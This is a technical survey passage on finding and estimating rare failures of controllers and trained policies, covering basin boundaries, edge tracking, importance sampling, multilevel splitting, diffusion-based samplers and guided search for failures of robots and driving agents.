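The theorem also gives the size of the head. With 10,000 oscillators, the nearest boundary to the untwisted state is about 2.2 away. A line from that state in a random direction first leaves the basin at a distance of about 52, while a typical point in the basin is about 181 away. A straight line from the attractor to a random initial state crosses about 2,500 boundaries. These boundaries are flat, so a basin can be very tangled without being fractal. The corresponding geometric results for sine coupling are still open.

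The basin boundaries of the same ring can also become fractal. In *Basin Metamorphosis in Coupled Phase Oscillators*, Yan, Ozawa and colleagues (2026) added a constant shift to each phase difference in the original sine equation. On flat slices through the state space of 80 oscillators, the boundary's dimension rose from about 1 without the shift towards 2 as the shift approached π/2. The attractors stayed regular throughout, so a fractal boundary does not require chaotic attractors. Runs also took longer to settle, especially those that started near a boundary.

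### Rare states with compact basins

The basin of a rare state need not have tentacles. *Rare but stable* (Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti, 2026) studies swarmalators, units that move around a ring while their internal rhythms synchronise. In the model, every unit interacts with every other. It has many twisted and clustered states, but a million random starts at each system size reached none of them.

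The researchers then started from these states and gave every coordinate a random kick. The system returned to a state with q twists after kicks with a standard deviation of up to about 0.46/√(q² + 1), which is 0.046 radians for ten twists. It never returned after much larger kicks. On the oscillator ring, however, the system still returned after some of the largest kicks.

This is a counterexample to the idea that every stable state in a large system has a far-reaching basin, but it does not contradict Zhang and Strogatz's counting argument. Most of these rare states are only neutrally stable, meaning that after a small kick the system may settle into a different state nearby. Their basins have no volume, so they fill none of the state space. They are also equilibria, so they are not hidden attractors in Kuznetsov's sense, even though the paper calls them hidden. A compact failure region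 of this kind would be harder for a tester to find than a tentacled one, because no part of it extends to where most random starts fall.

### Solvers that assign starts to the wrong basin

Some reports of fractal basins are artefacts of the numerical method. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, simulated soft discs packed into a square. From any starting arrangement, the discs should move steadily downhill in energy until they jam, and the basin of a jammed packing is the set of arrangements that lead to it. Following that path accurately is slow, so most earlier studies used optimisers, which reach a jammed packing by a faster route.

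Faster optimisers usually reach a different packing from the one an accurate differential equation solver finds. Suryadevara and colleagues compared two popular optimisers, FIRE and L-BFGS, with such a solver on 10,000 random starts. The share of starts that the optimisers assigned to the right basin fell exponentially with the number of discs and was practically zero above about 64 discs. On a slice of 640,000 starts with 128 discs, neither optimiser assigned any start to the right basin. Basins that were smooth under the accurate solver appeared as scattered fragments under the optimisers, and the measured dimension of their boundaries rose from about 1.1 to 1.3.

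Unlike the errors for the driven pendulum, these errors did not cancel out. The optimisers also shifted the average energy of the packings they found, so even the overall statistics were biased.

A tester who speeds up a simulation with larger time steps or looser tolerances runs a similar risk. To avoid it, Suryadevara and colleagues tightened the solver's tolerance until a set of random starting states no longer switched basins from one setting to the next. Under a chaotic policy, individual outcomes may keep changing however tight the tolerance is, but the tester can still check that the failure rate stops changing.

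### Following the boundary

Mapping an entire boundary is infeasible in many dimensions, but a simulation can follow one path along it. Most trajectories that start near a boundary soon leave it, but one that started exactly on it would stay there and approach an edge state, an unstable state or set that attracts trajectories confined to the boundary. An edge state may be an equilibrium, a cycle or something more complicated. *Emergence of chaos and fractality in the basin boundary* (2026) describes a fluid flow with a chaotic edge state.

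Edge tracking finds such states using only ordinary forward simulations:

1. Bracket the boundary with two starts that have different outcomes, such as recovery and a fall. If the loop responds continuously, a straight line between them must cross the boundary.
2. Bisect the line. Run the midpoint to see where it ends, keep the half whose endpoints still have different outcomes, and repeat until the gap is smaller than ε₁. Twenty halvings shrink it about a million times.
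3. Run both endpoints forward until they are more than ε₂ apart. Until then, they follow the boundary on either side.
4. Bisect between the two new states, and continue from there.

Together, the segments approximate a trajectory on the boundary. If neighbouring trajectories separate at a rate λ, each forward run lasts about ln(ε₂/ε₁)/λ. In the flawed weak-motor pendulum, the tracked trajectory would rotate at an energy close to 3mgl. Because that controller switches abruptly from braking to pushing, the two runs would separate immediately, however close they started, so the tracker would have to bisect very often.

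### Edge states in ocean models

*Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation* (Börner, Mehling and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a climate model with about 100,000 variables, far more than any robot has. In the model, the Atlantic circulation that carries heat northwards can be strong or weak under the same conditions. The researchers blended saved states from two earlier simulations, one near each attractor, variable by variable to make nine intermediate starts. After 200 simulated years, the circulation had stayed strong only in the run that started closest to the strong state, so the boundary lay between that start and the next. Each round of nine parallel runs narrows the interval containing the boundary tenfold.

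Repeating the tracking cycle 39 times gave a path of about 1,400 years. After the first 200 years, the circulation began to oscillate irregularly with a period of about 118 years, which suggests a chaotic edge state. The tracking simulations covered at least 20,000 model years in total, which would take one processor roughly a month to run.

The deep North Atlantic was less salty in the edge state than in either attractor, so the edge state was not simply intermediate between the two. A warning system that only tracks progress from the good state towards the bad one could therefore give a misleading reading near the boundary. Börner and colleagues also found that, as carbon dioxide rises, the strong state collides with the edge state and disappears. A tester could look for the same kind of collision in a robot by tracking its edge state while increasing the payload.

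Börner, von der Heydt and colleagues used a more detailed global ocean model, with a grid spacing of about one degree, in *Critical ocean physics on the edge of AMOC instability* (2026). They held the atmosphere to a fixed yearly cycle because, without chaotic weather, the edge state was nearly constant and the computation became feasible. The first bisection produced two starting states with circulation strengths of 7.6 and 7.2, compared with about 21 in the strong state and 0 in the collapsed state. Both fell below 4 within five years, but one then recovered and the other collapsed. The tracked path settled near 3.2 after about 1,050 years.

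### What edge tracking needs

Neither ocean study involves a controller, but edge tracking should also work for a policy in a simulator if several conditions hold. The most important is having a known example of each outcome. Edge tracking can't find an unknown kind of failure, so another kind of search has to find the first example, for instance by disturbing a legged robot until it falls.

The tester must also be able to set every state variable freely. Blending two saved states is easy in an ocean model, but the average of two robot poses may put a foot through the floor. If the policy has a memory, or the controller acts on old measurements, the tester must blend the memory or measurements too. On a physical robot, nobody can set the joint speeds and contact forces precisely enough.

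Random disturbances must be identical in every run, or the same starting state could lead to either outcome. Each run also has to last until its outcome is clear, which takes longest for runs that start near the boundary.

Even then, the tracker follows only one path. A line may cross a tangled boundary thousands of times, and bisection finds just one of the crossings. The boundary may also contain several edge states. Yan and colleagues repeated the tracking from many pairs of starting states in a ring of five oscillators and reached three different saddles, of which a single run would have found only one.

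### Detecting boundaries by stretching

Another approach looks for the boundary without classifying outcomes. Neighbouring trajectories on opposite sides of a boundary end far apart, so starts near it should show strong stretching. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures this:

σ(x₀, T) = (1/T) ln ‖∂x(T)/∂x₀‖

The norm is the largest factor by which a tiny change in the start x₀ grows or shrinks by time T. Computing σ for many starts gives a finite-time Lyapunov field, and basin boundaries can appear as ridges in this field.

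Beneitez, Duguet and colleagues (2020), in *Edge manifold as a Lagrangian Coherent Structure in a high-dimensional state space*, demonstrate this on models of fluid flow. The simplest has two variables:

ẋ₁ = −0.1875x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ − x₁²

The attractor at (0, 0) represents smooth flow, and the one at (−0.75, −0.5625) represents turbulence. An edge state lies between them at (−0.25, −0.0625). Linearising there gives a growth rate of 0.093, so a small gap between two trajectories near the boundary grows by a factor of about 270 over the 60 time units used. Close to either attractor, such a gap shrinks by a factor of more than 70,000, so the ridge in growth along the boundary is easy to see.

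Beneitez and colleagues found the same kind of ridge in full fluid simulations. They also used the exponents to guide bisection, and report that this works better than classical edge tracking, which keeps only a yes or no from each run. The usual calculation of the exponents takes a lot of computation because it needs two extra runs per state variable for every start, or 100 extra runs for a robot with 50 variables. Methods that compute only the largest exponent need less. A related method adds up the speed of the state along a single run from each start, then compares the totals of neighbouring starts to find abrupt changes.

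Nasir and Zenati computed these fields for trained policies, mostly in small grid worlds where an agent must avoid obstacles. They interpret a ridge beside an obstacle as a safety barrier the policy has learned. In a world with one wall, the average exponent beside the wall rose from 0.004 before training to 0.099 after 1,200 episodes. Among scattered blocks, it barely changed, from 0.085 to 0.081, even though training removed nearly all of the persistent traps. Strong stretching beside an obstacle is therefore poor evidence of learned avoidance. A ridge can also form where trajectories pass an obstacle on different sides and then meet again at the goal, so the tester still has to check where the trajectories end.

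### Chaos under trained locomotion policies

Over a long run, the average stretching rate becomes the ordinary Lyapunov exponent, which describes the motion as a whole instead of the boundary. Young and Pugeault estimated these exponents from 20 starts and 1,000 steps for each policy, with three separately trained policies for each algorithm and task. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion in all four locomotion tasks: standing, walking and running with a two-legged walker, and running with a simulated cheetah.

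A walking controller can be chaotic without failing, as Dreamer V3 was when balancing a pole. Two runs that start almost identically may soon differ in the timing of their footsteps, yet both can stay upright and earn high rewards. A low exponent does not indicate success either, because a controller that took no action had a largest Lyapunov exponent of zero and earned much less than the trained policies.

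Young and Pugeault therefore also measured whether the rewards diverge. The rewards did not diverge on the cart-pole tasks, even under Dreamer V3, but they did on the locomotion tasks, as with the walking policy whose total reward depended on a difference of 0.0005 degrees in torso angle. To reduce this sensitivity, Young and Pugeault added a penalty for diverging trajectories to Dreamer V3's training. They report that the resulting policies were less chaotic and more robust to sensor noise.

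A chaotic walk can also be a long transient. The passive walker has a chaotic gait at a slope of 0.019 and no stable gait on steeper slopes, but on slopes just above 0.019 it may take many irregular steps before it falls. A Lyapunov exponent measured during those steps could be close to the one measured on the attractor. To tell a transient from an attractor, a tester needs longer runs or an edge state that shows how far the gait is from the basin boundary.

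## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Plain sampling is impractical for very rare failures. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calculates that estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 10% takes about 10¹¹ rollouts. Two families of methods reduce that number, and both date from the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). Importance sampling draws starting states and disturbances from a distribution that makes failures common, then corrects the count for that change. Splitting copies the rollouts that come closest to failure and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before.

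### Importance sampling

Let x stand for everything random in one rollout, meaning the starting state and all the disturbances, and let ρ(x) be its density under the reference distribution. The probability of failure is

p = ∫ 1_F(x) ρ(x) dx

where 1_F(x) is 1 if x leads to failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by another density q, called the proposal, leaves the integral unchanged. The tester can therefore draw N samples from q instead of ρ and compute

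p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1_F(xᵢ) ρ(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio ρ/q is the importance weight. If the proposal q makes a failing sample 1,000 times as likely as it is under ρ, that sample counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated runs, as long as q is positive wherever failures can occur.

The best possible proposal is

q*(x) = 1_F(x) ρ(x)/p

Every draw from the proposal q* is a failure with weight p, so a single rollout gives p exactly and the variance is zero. We can't use q* directly because writing it down requires knowing p and the failure set. A good practical proposal approximates q* by producing mostly failures, in roughly their natural proportions.

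Suppose a robot receives one sideways push, x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and falls if x is above 4.5. The probability of a fall is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. If the proposal is a normal distribution centred on 4.5, about half the draws cause falls, and each fall has weight exp(10.125 − 4.5x). With 1,000 draws, the relative standard error is about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 58 million rollouts to reach the same error.

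### Long horizons and many dimensions

When a disturbance acts at every time step, the weight of a rollout is a product over its T steps:

weight = ∏ ρ(w(t))/q(w(t) | x(t))

Here x(t) is the state and w(t) the disturbance, as in the closed-loop equation. Corso and colleagues show that the physics terms cancel, so the tester needs only the densities of the quantities under the tester's control. If the policy is deterministic, these quantities are the disturbances and the initial state.

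Small mismatches in the proposal also multiply across disturbances. Suppose the proposal is 20% too wide for each of 200 normally distributed disturbances that have nothing to do with the failure. This raises the average squared weight by only 5% for one disturbance but by a factor of about 18,000 for all 200, so the tester needs roughly 18,000 times as many rollouts. If the proposal is 20% too narrow, the factor is about 3 × 10¹⁶. In both cases nearly all the weights are tiny, and the average depends on a few enormous ones that a typical sample doesn't contain, so the typical estimate and its calculated error are both too small.

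The cross-entropy method searches for a good proposal in stages. The tester draws samples, treats the 20% that came closest to failure as if they had failed, and fits a new proposal to them using their importance weights. The tester then samples from the new proposal and repeats the process until the closest 20% are all failures. Each fit minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the ideal proposal for that stage and the fitted one. Corso and colleagues extend the method to closed loops by training the proposal as a second policy that chooses each disturbance based on the current state.

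A mixture of several normal distributions can cover several failure regions, but fitting one in many dimensions takes a lot of data. With 202 dimensions, the covariance matrix of each component has 20,503 separate entries. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, had 2,000 samples for each fit and eight components. They replaced each full matrix with

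C = WWᵀ + σ²I

where W has only eight columns and σ² is the variance in all other directions. This reduces the number of entries to about 1,600 per component. It assumes that failures differ from ordinary rollouts mainly along a few directions.

The table compares the two kinds of mixture, both fitted by the cross-entropy method, with the average error over 50 trials.

| Test | Dimensions | True failure probability | Error, low-rank | Error, full-rank |
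|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with four failure regions | 60 | 9.33 × 10⁻⁴ | +0.1% | −99.9% |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 200 | 9.39 × 10⁻⁴ | +0.4% | −99.9% |
| F-16 pulling out of a dive | 202 | 6.11 × 10⁻⁴ | −49% | −99.9% |

On the oscillator, the full-rank estimates varied by less than 0.1% of the true probability, so repeating the test would not have shown that they were about a thousand times too low.

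The F-16 test is the closest to a controller in use. An automatic system levels the wings and pulls the nose up while its roll and pitch sensors drift, and the aircraft can fail by hitting the ground or by stalling. The full-rank proposals produced only stalls, while the low-rank ones produced both kinds of failure. After about 69,000 rollouts, the low-rank estimate still averaged only half the true value. Plain sampling with that many rollouts would have produced about 42 failures and a relative error of 15%, so importance sampling made this estimate worse.

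### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Splitting does without a proposal. It relies on a score function, a number that says how close a rollout has come to failure, such as the robot's largest lean so far. For a rising series of levels L₁ to L_m, with failure at L_m,

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m

where p_k is the probability that a rollout reaches level L_k, given that it has reached the level before. Each factor can be large enough to estimate by counting.

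The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Run N rollouts from the reference distribution and record the highest score each one reaches.
2. Set the level Z to the K-th lowest of these scores.
3. Discard every rollout whose highest score is Z or less.
4. Replace each discarded rollout with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The copy follows the survivor to its first state with a score above Z and continues from there with fresh disturbances.
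5. Multiply a running weight, which starts at 1, by the share of rollouts that survived.
6. Return to step 2 until Z reaches the failure level. The estimate is the running weight times the share of the final rollouts that fail.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any score function and any choice of N and K. Every failing state's score must reach the final level, but some safe states may reach it too.

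Ties must be handled carefully because a copy shares part of its parent's path and may have exactly the same highest score. In a test with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, Bréhier and colleagues tried a version that always discarded exactly K rollouts, even when more were tied at the level, and got an estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻¹². Another version that also let copies start from states exactly at the level gave about half the true value. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Gozzo, 2025) gives an algorithm for pricing financial options with both features, so anyone who adapts it to a simulator with coarse time steps should check it for this bias.

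### What splitting costs

For N rollouts per level, López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, approximate the relative variance of the estimate as

Σ (1 − p_k)/(p_k N)

If half the rollouts pass each of 20 levels, the probability of failure is 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 rollouts per level, the relative variance is 20/1,000, so the relative error is about 14%. Plain sampling would need about 52 million rollouts for the same precision.

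Splitting appears to need only about 10,500 rollouts, because the first level takes 1,000 and each of the other 19 levels replaces about 500. Many of these are shorter than a full rollout, since a copy starts partway along. But the formula assumes that the rollouts at each level are independent, which isn't true of copies of the same parent. In one small run by Bréhier and colleagues, all 20 final rollouts descended from two of the original ones.

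Copies of a rollout diverge on their own only if disturbances push them apart. López and Azarbahram require the simulator to be able to restart from a saved state and to use new random numbers after each restart. If the policy has memory, the saved state must include it. If the disturbances are weak, a copy made late in a rollout may have too little time left to end differently from its parent.

### Copies in a deterministic loop

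Without disturbances, copying a rollout achieves nothing, because the copy retraces its parent's path and reaches exactly the same score. All the randomness is in the starting state, so the tester has to change the start and run the whole rollout again. If the start x has a standard normal distribution in every variable, a suitable change is

x′ = √(1 − s²) x + s z

where z is a fresh draw from the same distribution and s is a step size between 0 and 1. The tester runs the loop from x′ and keeps the new start if its score is still above the current level. Otherwise the tester goes back to x. Repeating this many times samples from all the starts above the level that the moves can reach, in their natural proportions. The same method works for recorded disturbances if x includes the whole sequence.

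These moves take up most of the computation. If each of the 1,000 rollouts gets ten moves at 19 levels, that adds 190,000 full rollouts. The total of 191,000 is about 270 times fewer than plain sampling needs, rather than the 5,000 times fewer given by the simple count. Too few moves leave the copies correlated and bias the estimate. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) notes that both problems disappear only as the number of moves goes to infinity.

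Their formula for the computation required also shows when splitting is more efficient than plain sampling. If drawing an independent rollout above any given level took only as much computation as one ordinary rollout, splitting would already be more efficient at a failure probability of 10%, ignoring the time spent sorting scores. If each such draw takes ten rollouts, splitting is more efficient only for failures rarer than about one in 450.

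The step size s must be large enough to spread the copies apart but small enough that most moves don't fall below the level, where the tester rejects them. Under a chaotic policy like that of Young and Pugeault's simulated walker, there may be no good step size, because the score after even a tiny move might be nearly unrelated to the score before it. Adding artificial noise would make the copies diverge, but the tester would then be estimating the failure probability of a different, noisier loop.

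Gradients can make splitting's moves more effective in many dimensions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a small language model's top choice for the next token is a particular token, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It applies splitting to the model's internal activations and moves the copies using the gradient of a density fitted to typical activations. Importance sampling over input texts often found no text that triggered the token, so its estimate was zero. Splitting largely avoided this problem, but it estimates the probability under the fitted density, which may be wrong in the tail.

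### Samplers built on diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples through many small denoising steps. Adding a gradient at each step steers the samples towards a chosen property. Two methods from 2026 use this steering to produce rare events.

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, train a diffusion model on pairs of an input x, such as a throttle signal, and the resulting motion y. If p_θ is the density the model has learned, DiffTilt aims to sample from

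p_β(x, y) ∝ p_θ(x, y) exp(βS(x, y))

where S is a learned score that should be higher for failures and β sets how strongly it steers. Only x goes into the real simulator, so every failure the method reports is genuine even if the predicted y is wrong. For a deterministic system, the method amounts to importance sampling over the inputs.

The guarantee depends on the score. Tilting raises the share of failures if failures tend to score higher than other runs. If every failure scores at least m above every non-failure, the share of failures among the samples is at least

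1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p) e^(−βm))

where p is now the probability of failure under p_θ. For p = 10⁻⁶ and βm = 20, that is 99.8%.

On a benchmark with five cars driving in a line, DiffTilt found a violation of the minimum gap in all ten runs, after an average of 10 to 18 simulations depending on the size of the first batch. FReaK, a search method that fits a linear model to the system, needed an average of 110.5 simulations. But DiffTilt first trained on 4,000 input–motion pairs, and with 500 pairs it found a violation in only five or six of ten runs. FReaK needed about 350 simulations for all six requirements on the car benchmark combined, so DiffTilt's training would save simulations overall only if there were many more requirements to test or if recorded data were already available. Khandait and colleagues report no failure probabilities, and computing one would require both the reference density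 and the density from which the sampler actually draws.

DireSMC does estimate probabilities. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, combine importance weights with the copying used in splitting. A population of samples goes through the denoising steps together, and at each step the method does the following:

1. It nudges each sample towards the event, using the gradient of a smooth reward.
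2. It updates each sample's weight to correct for the nudge.
3. If a few weights dominate, it copies heavy samples, drops light ones and makes small random moves to separate the copies.

For an event of the form φ(x) ≥ τ, where φ is a measured quantity and τ a threshold, the final reward is log Φ((φ(x) − τ)/δ). Φ is the normal distribution function, and δ sets how smooth the edge of the event is. The smoothing is necessary because a yes-or-no reward has no useful gradient. Subedi and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any reward if the small random moves are exact, but the moves in their experiments are only approximate.

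The method was tested on a mixture of normal distributions and on a climate emulator, where the event was an unusually hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest.

| Probability of the event | Estimate divided by reference | Spread between runs | Speed-up over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 7% | 9× |
| 2.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 11% | 47× |
| 1.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413× |

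The speed-ups already account for steering, which makes each sample take roughly seven or eight times as much computation. They are larger for rarer failures because the spread of the steered estimates stays about the same while plain sampling gets worse.

The estimate is the event's probability under the diffusion model, which may differ from its probability in the real system. For a controller, the model would have to generate realistic disturbances or whole rollouts, and it would have learned the rarest ones from very few examples. The steering also needs the gradient of the outcome with respect to the sample, which many robot simulators do not provide.

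### A failure region without warning

Suppose the robot in the push example has a narrow fault in its policy that makes it also fall if x is between −2.0001 and −2, although pushes on either side of this strip do not make it fall. The score is the largest lean to the right, which grows steadily with x, and any fall gets the maximum score. The strip has a probability of 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the wide region above 4.5, so the true probability of a fall is 8.8 × 10⁻⁶.

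Importance sampling with the proposal centred on 4.5 still gives about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, with a calculated error of 7%, but this estimate misses 61% of the failure probability. Only about one in 37 billion samples of 1,000 draws would include a push from the strip. That push would have a weight of about 200 million and raise the estimated probability to around 200,000. The estimator is correct on average only because of these impossibly large estimates, which no tester will see. The cross-entropy method would not help, since every round moves the proposal further from the strip.

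Splitting with 1,000 rollouts and short moves does little better. There is a 0.54% chance that one of the first 1,000 pushes lands in the strip. Its copies would then replace the rest of the population, and the estimate would be about 0.001, more than 100 times too high. In nearly all other runs, the estimate is close to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. Ideal moves would solve the problem because they would sample from every push above the current level, including the strip. But a real move from a push of 4 would have to jump six units to land in the strip, which is 0.0001 wide.

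Bréhier and colleagues measured the same effect in a system where the score does rise on the way to both outcomes. In their system, a particle jostled by random forces can cross from one valley to another through an upper or a lower channel. In one setting, the total probability of crossing was about 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the upper channel accounted for 72% of it. When the score was the particle's horizontal position, 98% of the successful runs found only the lower channel, and their average estimate was 9.7 × 10⁻¹¹. One successful run in 2,000 found only the upper channel, and such runs gave an average estimate of 10⁻⁶. A tester who repeated the method 20 times would almost certainly get 20 low estimates. When the score was the distance from the start, about half of the successful runs found each channel.

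A further experiment indicates that the second route caused the problem, rather than the rarity of the event. Bréhier and colleagues tried four scores on a similar landscape with only one route, and all four gave similar errors. With two routes, one of the scores became much less reliable, although the probability of the event was about the same.

The ideal score is the probability of failure from the current state, called the committor. It accounts for every route to failure according to its probability, but knowing it would mean already knowing the failure probability we want to estimate. With an uninformative score, a search can miss failures entirely. DiffTilt never found a violation of either of two gear-shifting requirements in a car's automatic transmission, where many different inputs gave exactly the same score. FReaK found violations of both requirements in every run.

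### What an unbiased estimate guarantees

A single run of an unbiased estimator can give a lower limit on the true failure probability p, but not the upper limit that a safety case needs. If the estimate p̂ is never negative, it can exceed 20p at most 5% of the time, because otherwise its average would be above p. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at least p̂/20. There is no similar upper limit because an unbiased estimator can be far too low in nearly every run.

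Bréhier and colleagues recommend running splitting with several different scores and continuing until the confidence intervals overlap. This would reveal the missing channel, because splitting with the distance score finds it easily. It would miss the robot's strip if all the scores depended on how far the robot leans, because every run would then give the same wrong estimate.

Defensive importance sampling gives firmer protection by drawing some of the samples from the reference distribution itself. If half of them come from ρ and the rest from q, the weight is

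ρ(x)/(½ρ(x) + ½q(x))

which is never more than 2. Impossible estimates like 200,000 can no longer occur, and the variance is at most about twice that of plain sampling with the same number of rollouts. The method is still no better at finding an unknown region. With 1,000 draws, only 500 come from ρ, and the chance that any of them lands in the strip is 0.27%.

Only those reference draws can give an upper limit on p that covers every failure region, including unsuspected ones. After N rollouts without a failure, the limit is about 3/N, so showing that p is below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion failure-free rollouts. A tester who can't run that many needs a separate argument that no failure region was missed before claiming that p is below 10⁻⁹.

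## Searches for rare failures in robots and driving agents

When an agent rarely fails, a tester has few failures to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses training records from earlier versions of the agent, which failed much more often. These records include the starting conditions from which those versions failed.

The experiments tested two kinds of agent. One had to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and the agent failed if the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 metres. Each run began in one of about 60 million standing poses, taken from runs in which another trained agent had stayed up, so most of the falls were probably avoidable. The other agent drove a car on randomly shaped tracks in the racing simulator TORCS, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure.

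After roughly 300,000 training runs, the humanoid typically fell about once in 110,000 runs. Even a test of 300,000 random runs would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

### A predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues trained a network f(x, θ) to predict the probability that a run from the start x ends in failure. The input θ describes the version of the agent by how far its training had progressed and how much random noise the training program was adding to its actions. They trained the network on the starts, versions and outcomes recorded during the agent's training, leaving out the earliest stretch, when the agent failed very often. To examine the finished agent, the tester sets θ to the end of training with zero noise.

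The search then works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 starts from the reference distribution (1,000 for driving).
2. Run the agent only from the start with the highest predicted probability of failure.
3. Repeat with new starts until the agent fails.

This saves time because a prediction takes far less computation than a simulated run. Across five humanoid agents, the search found a fall after a median of 33 runs, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For five driving agents, the medians were 5 runs for the search and 1,000 for random testing. Finding a humanoid fall took about 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing would have taken 77 hours.

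A simpler search reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It needed a median of 10,000 runs to find a fall in the humanoid task. One of the five agents no longer fell from any of those starting conditions, though it still fell from others. The predictor did better because it could identify dangerous starting conditions that had never come up in training.

### From a failing run to a probability

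The search produces individual failing runs. To estimate the probability of failure, Uesato and colleagues used the same predictor for importance sampling. The tester controls only the start, while the agent and simulator may add randomness of their own, so each start x fails with some probability f*(x). For a proposal q and reference density ρ, the average squared contribution of a run is

∫ ρ(x)² f*(x)/q(x) dx

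This is smallest when q(x) is proportional to ρ(x)√f*(x). In practice, the tester draws starts from ρ, accepts each with probability √f(x), and runs the agent from each accepted start. Each failure counts as c/√f(x), where c is the average of √f over ρ.

For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues' method needed 15,000 runs to estimate the failure probability within a factor of three 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 510,000. For driving, their method needed 750 runs and plain sampling needed 11,000. They took the true probabilities from 20 million humanoid runs and 5 million driving runs. An estimate within a factor of three can still be almost two thirds too low, but the method also beat plain sampling at tighter tolerances.

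They also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved during training. Plain sampling found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one plain sampling would be expected to select. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the last version was not a safe choice.

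### A failure the predictor would miss

The method assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with the case

f*(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ)

where g measures how hard the start is and h how weak the agent is. Weak agents fail often, so their runs reveal g quickly. An error in h does no harm, because it multiplies every prediction by the same factor and leaves the ranking of starts unchanged.

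The assumption does not hold for failures that appear only late in training. Suppose the humanoid eventually learns a wide sidestep that saves it from many difficult poses but makes it trip when its feet start close together. Earlier versions stood still in that pose and stayed up, so the training data mark it as safe. The search runs only the most dangerous-looking start out of 10,000, so it would almost never try this one.

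The probability estimate could miss it too. Suppose such poses have a total probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and always cause a fall, but the predictor gives them √f = 0.001, a tenth of the average √f of 0.01. The guided sampler then picks them a tenth as often as plain sampling does. In 15,000 runs, it would have about a 0.7% chance of trying even one.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final failures look nothing like the earlier ones. One safeguard is that their humanoid predictor compares each start with the 32 most similar recorded ones and moves its prediction towards one half when none is close. This helps with unfamiliar poses, but not with a familiar pose that only the final agent gets wrong. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside the guided method, which at worst doubles the number of runs.

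### Neural bridge sampling

A method from 2020 needs no training records. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a continuous safety score S(x), where a run fails if the score is at or below a threshold γ. A population of samples moves from the reference density ρ towards failure through a series of densities

ρ_k(x) = ρ(x) exp(−β_k max(S(x) − γ, 0))

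The number β_k starts at zero and rises at each stage, which gives safe runs less and less weight. Unlike the hard levels used in splitting, these densities have a useful gradient, which the sampler follows towards failure.

The method estimates the probability of failure by multiplying the ratios between the total masses of successive densities. To estimate each ratio, it averages √(ρ_k/ρ_(k−1)) over samples from stage k − 1 and divides by the average of √(ρ_(k−1)/ρ_k) over samples from stage k. The estimate is most accurate when successive densities overlap, so at each stage a neural network learns a change of coordinates that brings them closer together by making the samples look normally distributed.

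The table gives the typical error relative to the true probability over ten trials. All methods had the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls for a full run. For the racing agents, the figures include only the spread between trials.

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified mountain car controller | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
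| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

The mountain car has a weak engine and must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Ivanov and colleagues had proved that their neural controller would score above 90 from every start at rest within a certain stretch of the valley. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the controller then missed that score in about 16 runs per million. The proof was still correct, but it covered only a line in the two-dimensional space of starting positions and speeds, and the failures lay beside that line. The failure region was so irregular that splitting did worse than plain sampling.

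The two racing agents learned to drive from images on randomly generated tracks. Their average scores were almost the same, 903 and 899, but AttentionAgentRacer scored 150 or less about 2.6 times as often. This difference would be hard to detect with ordinary testing, because even the two million runs that provided the reference values would have contained only about 50 failures for AttentionAgentRacer and 19 for the other agent.

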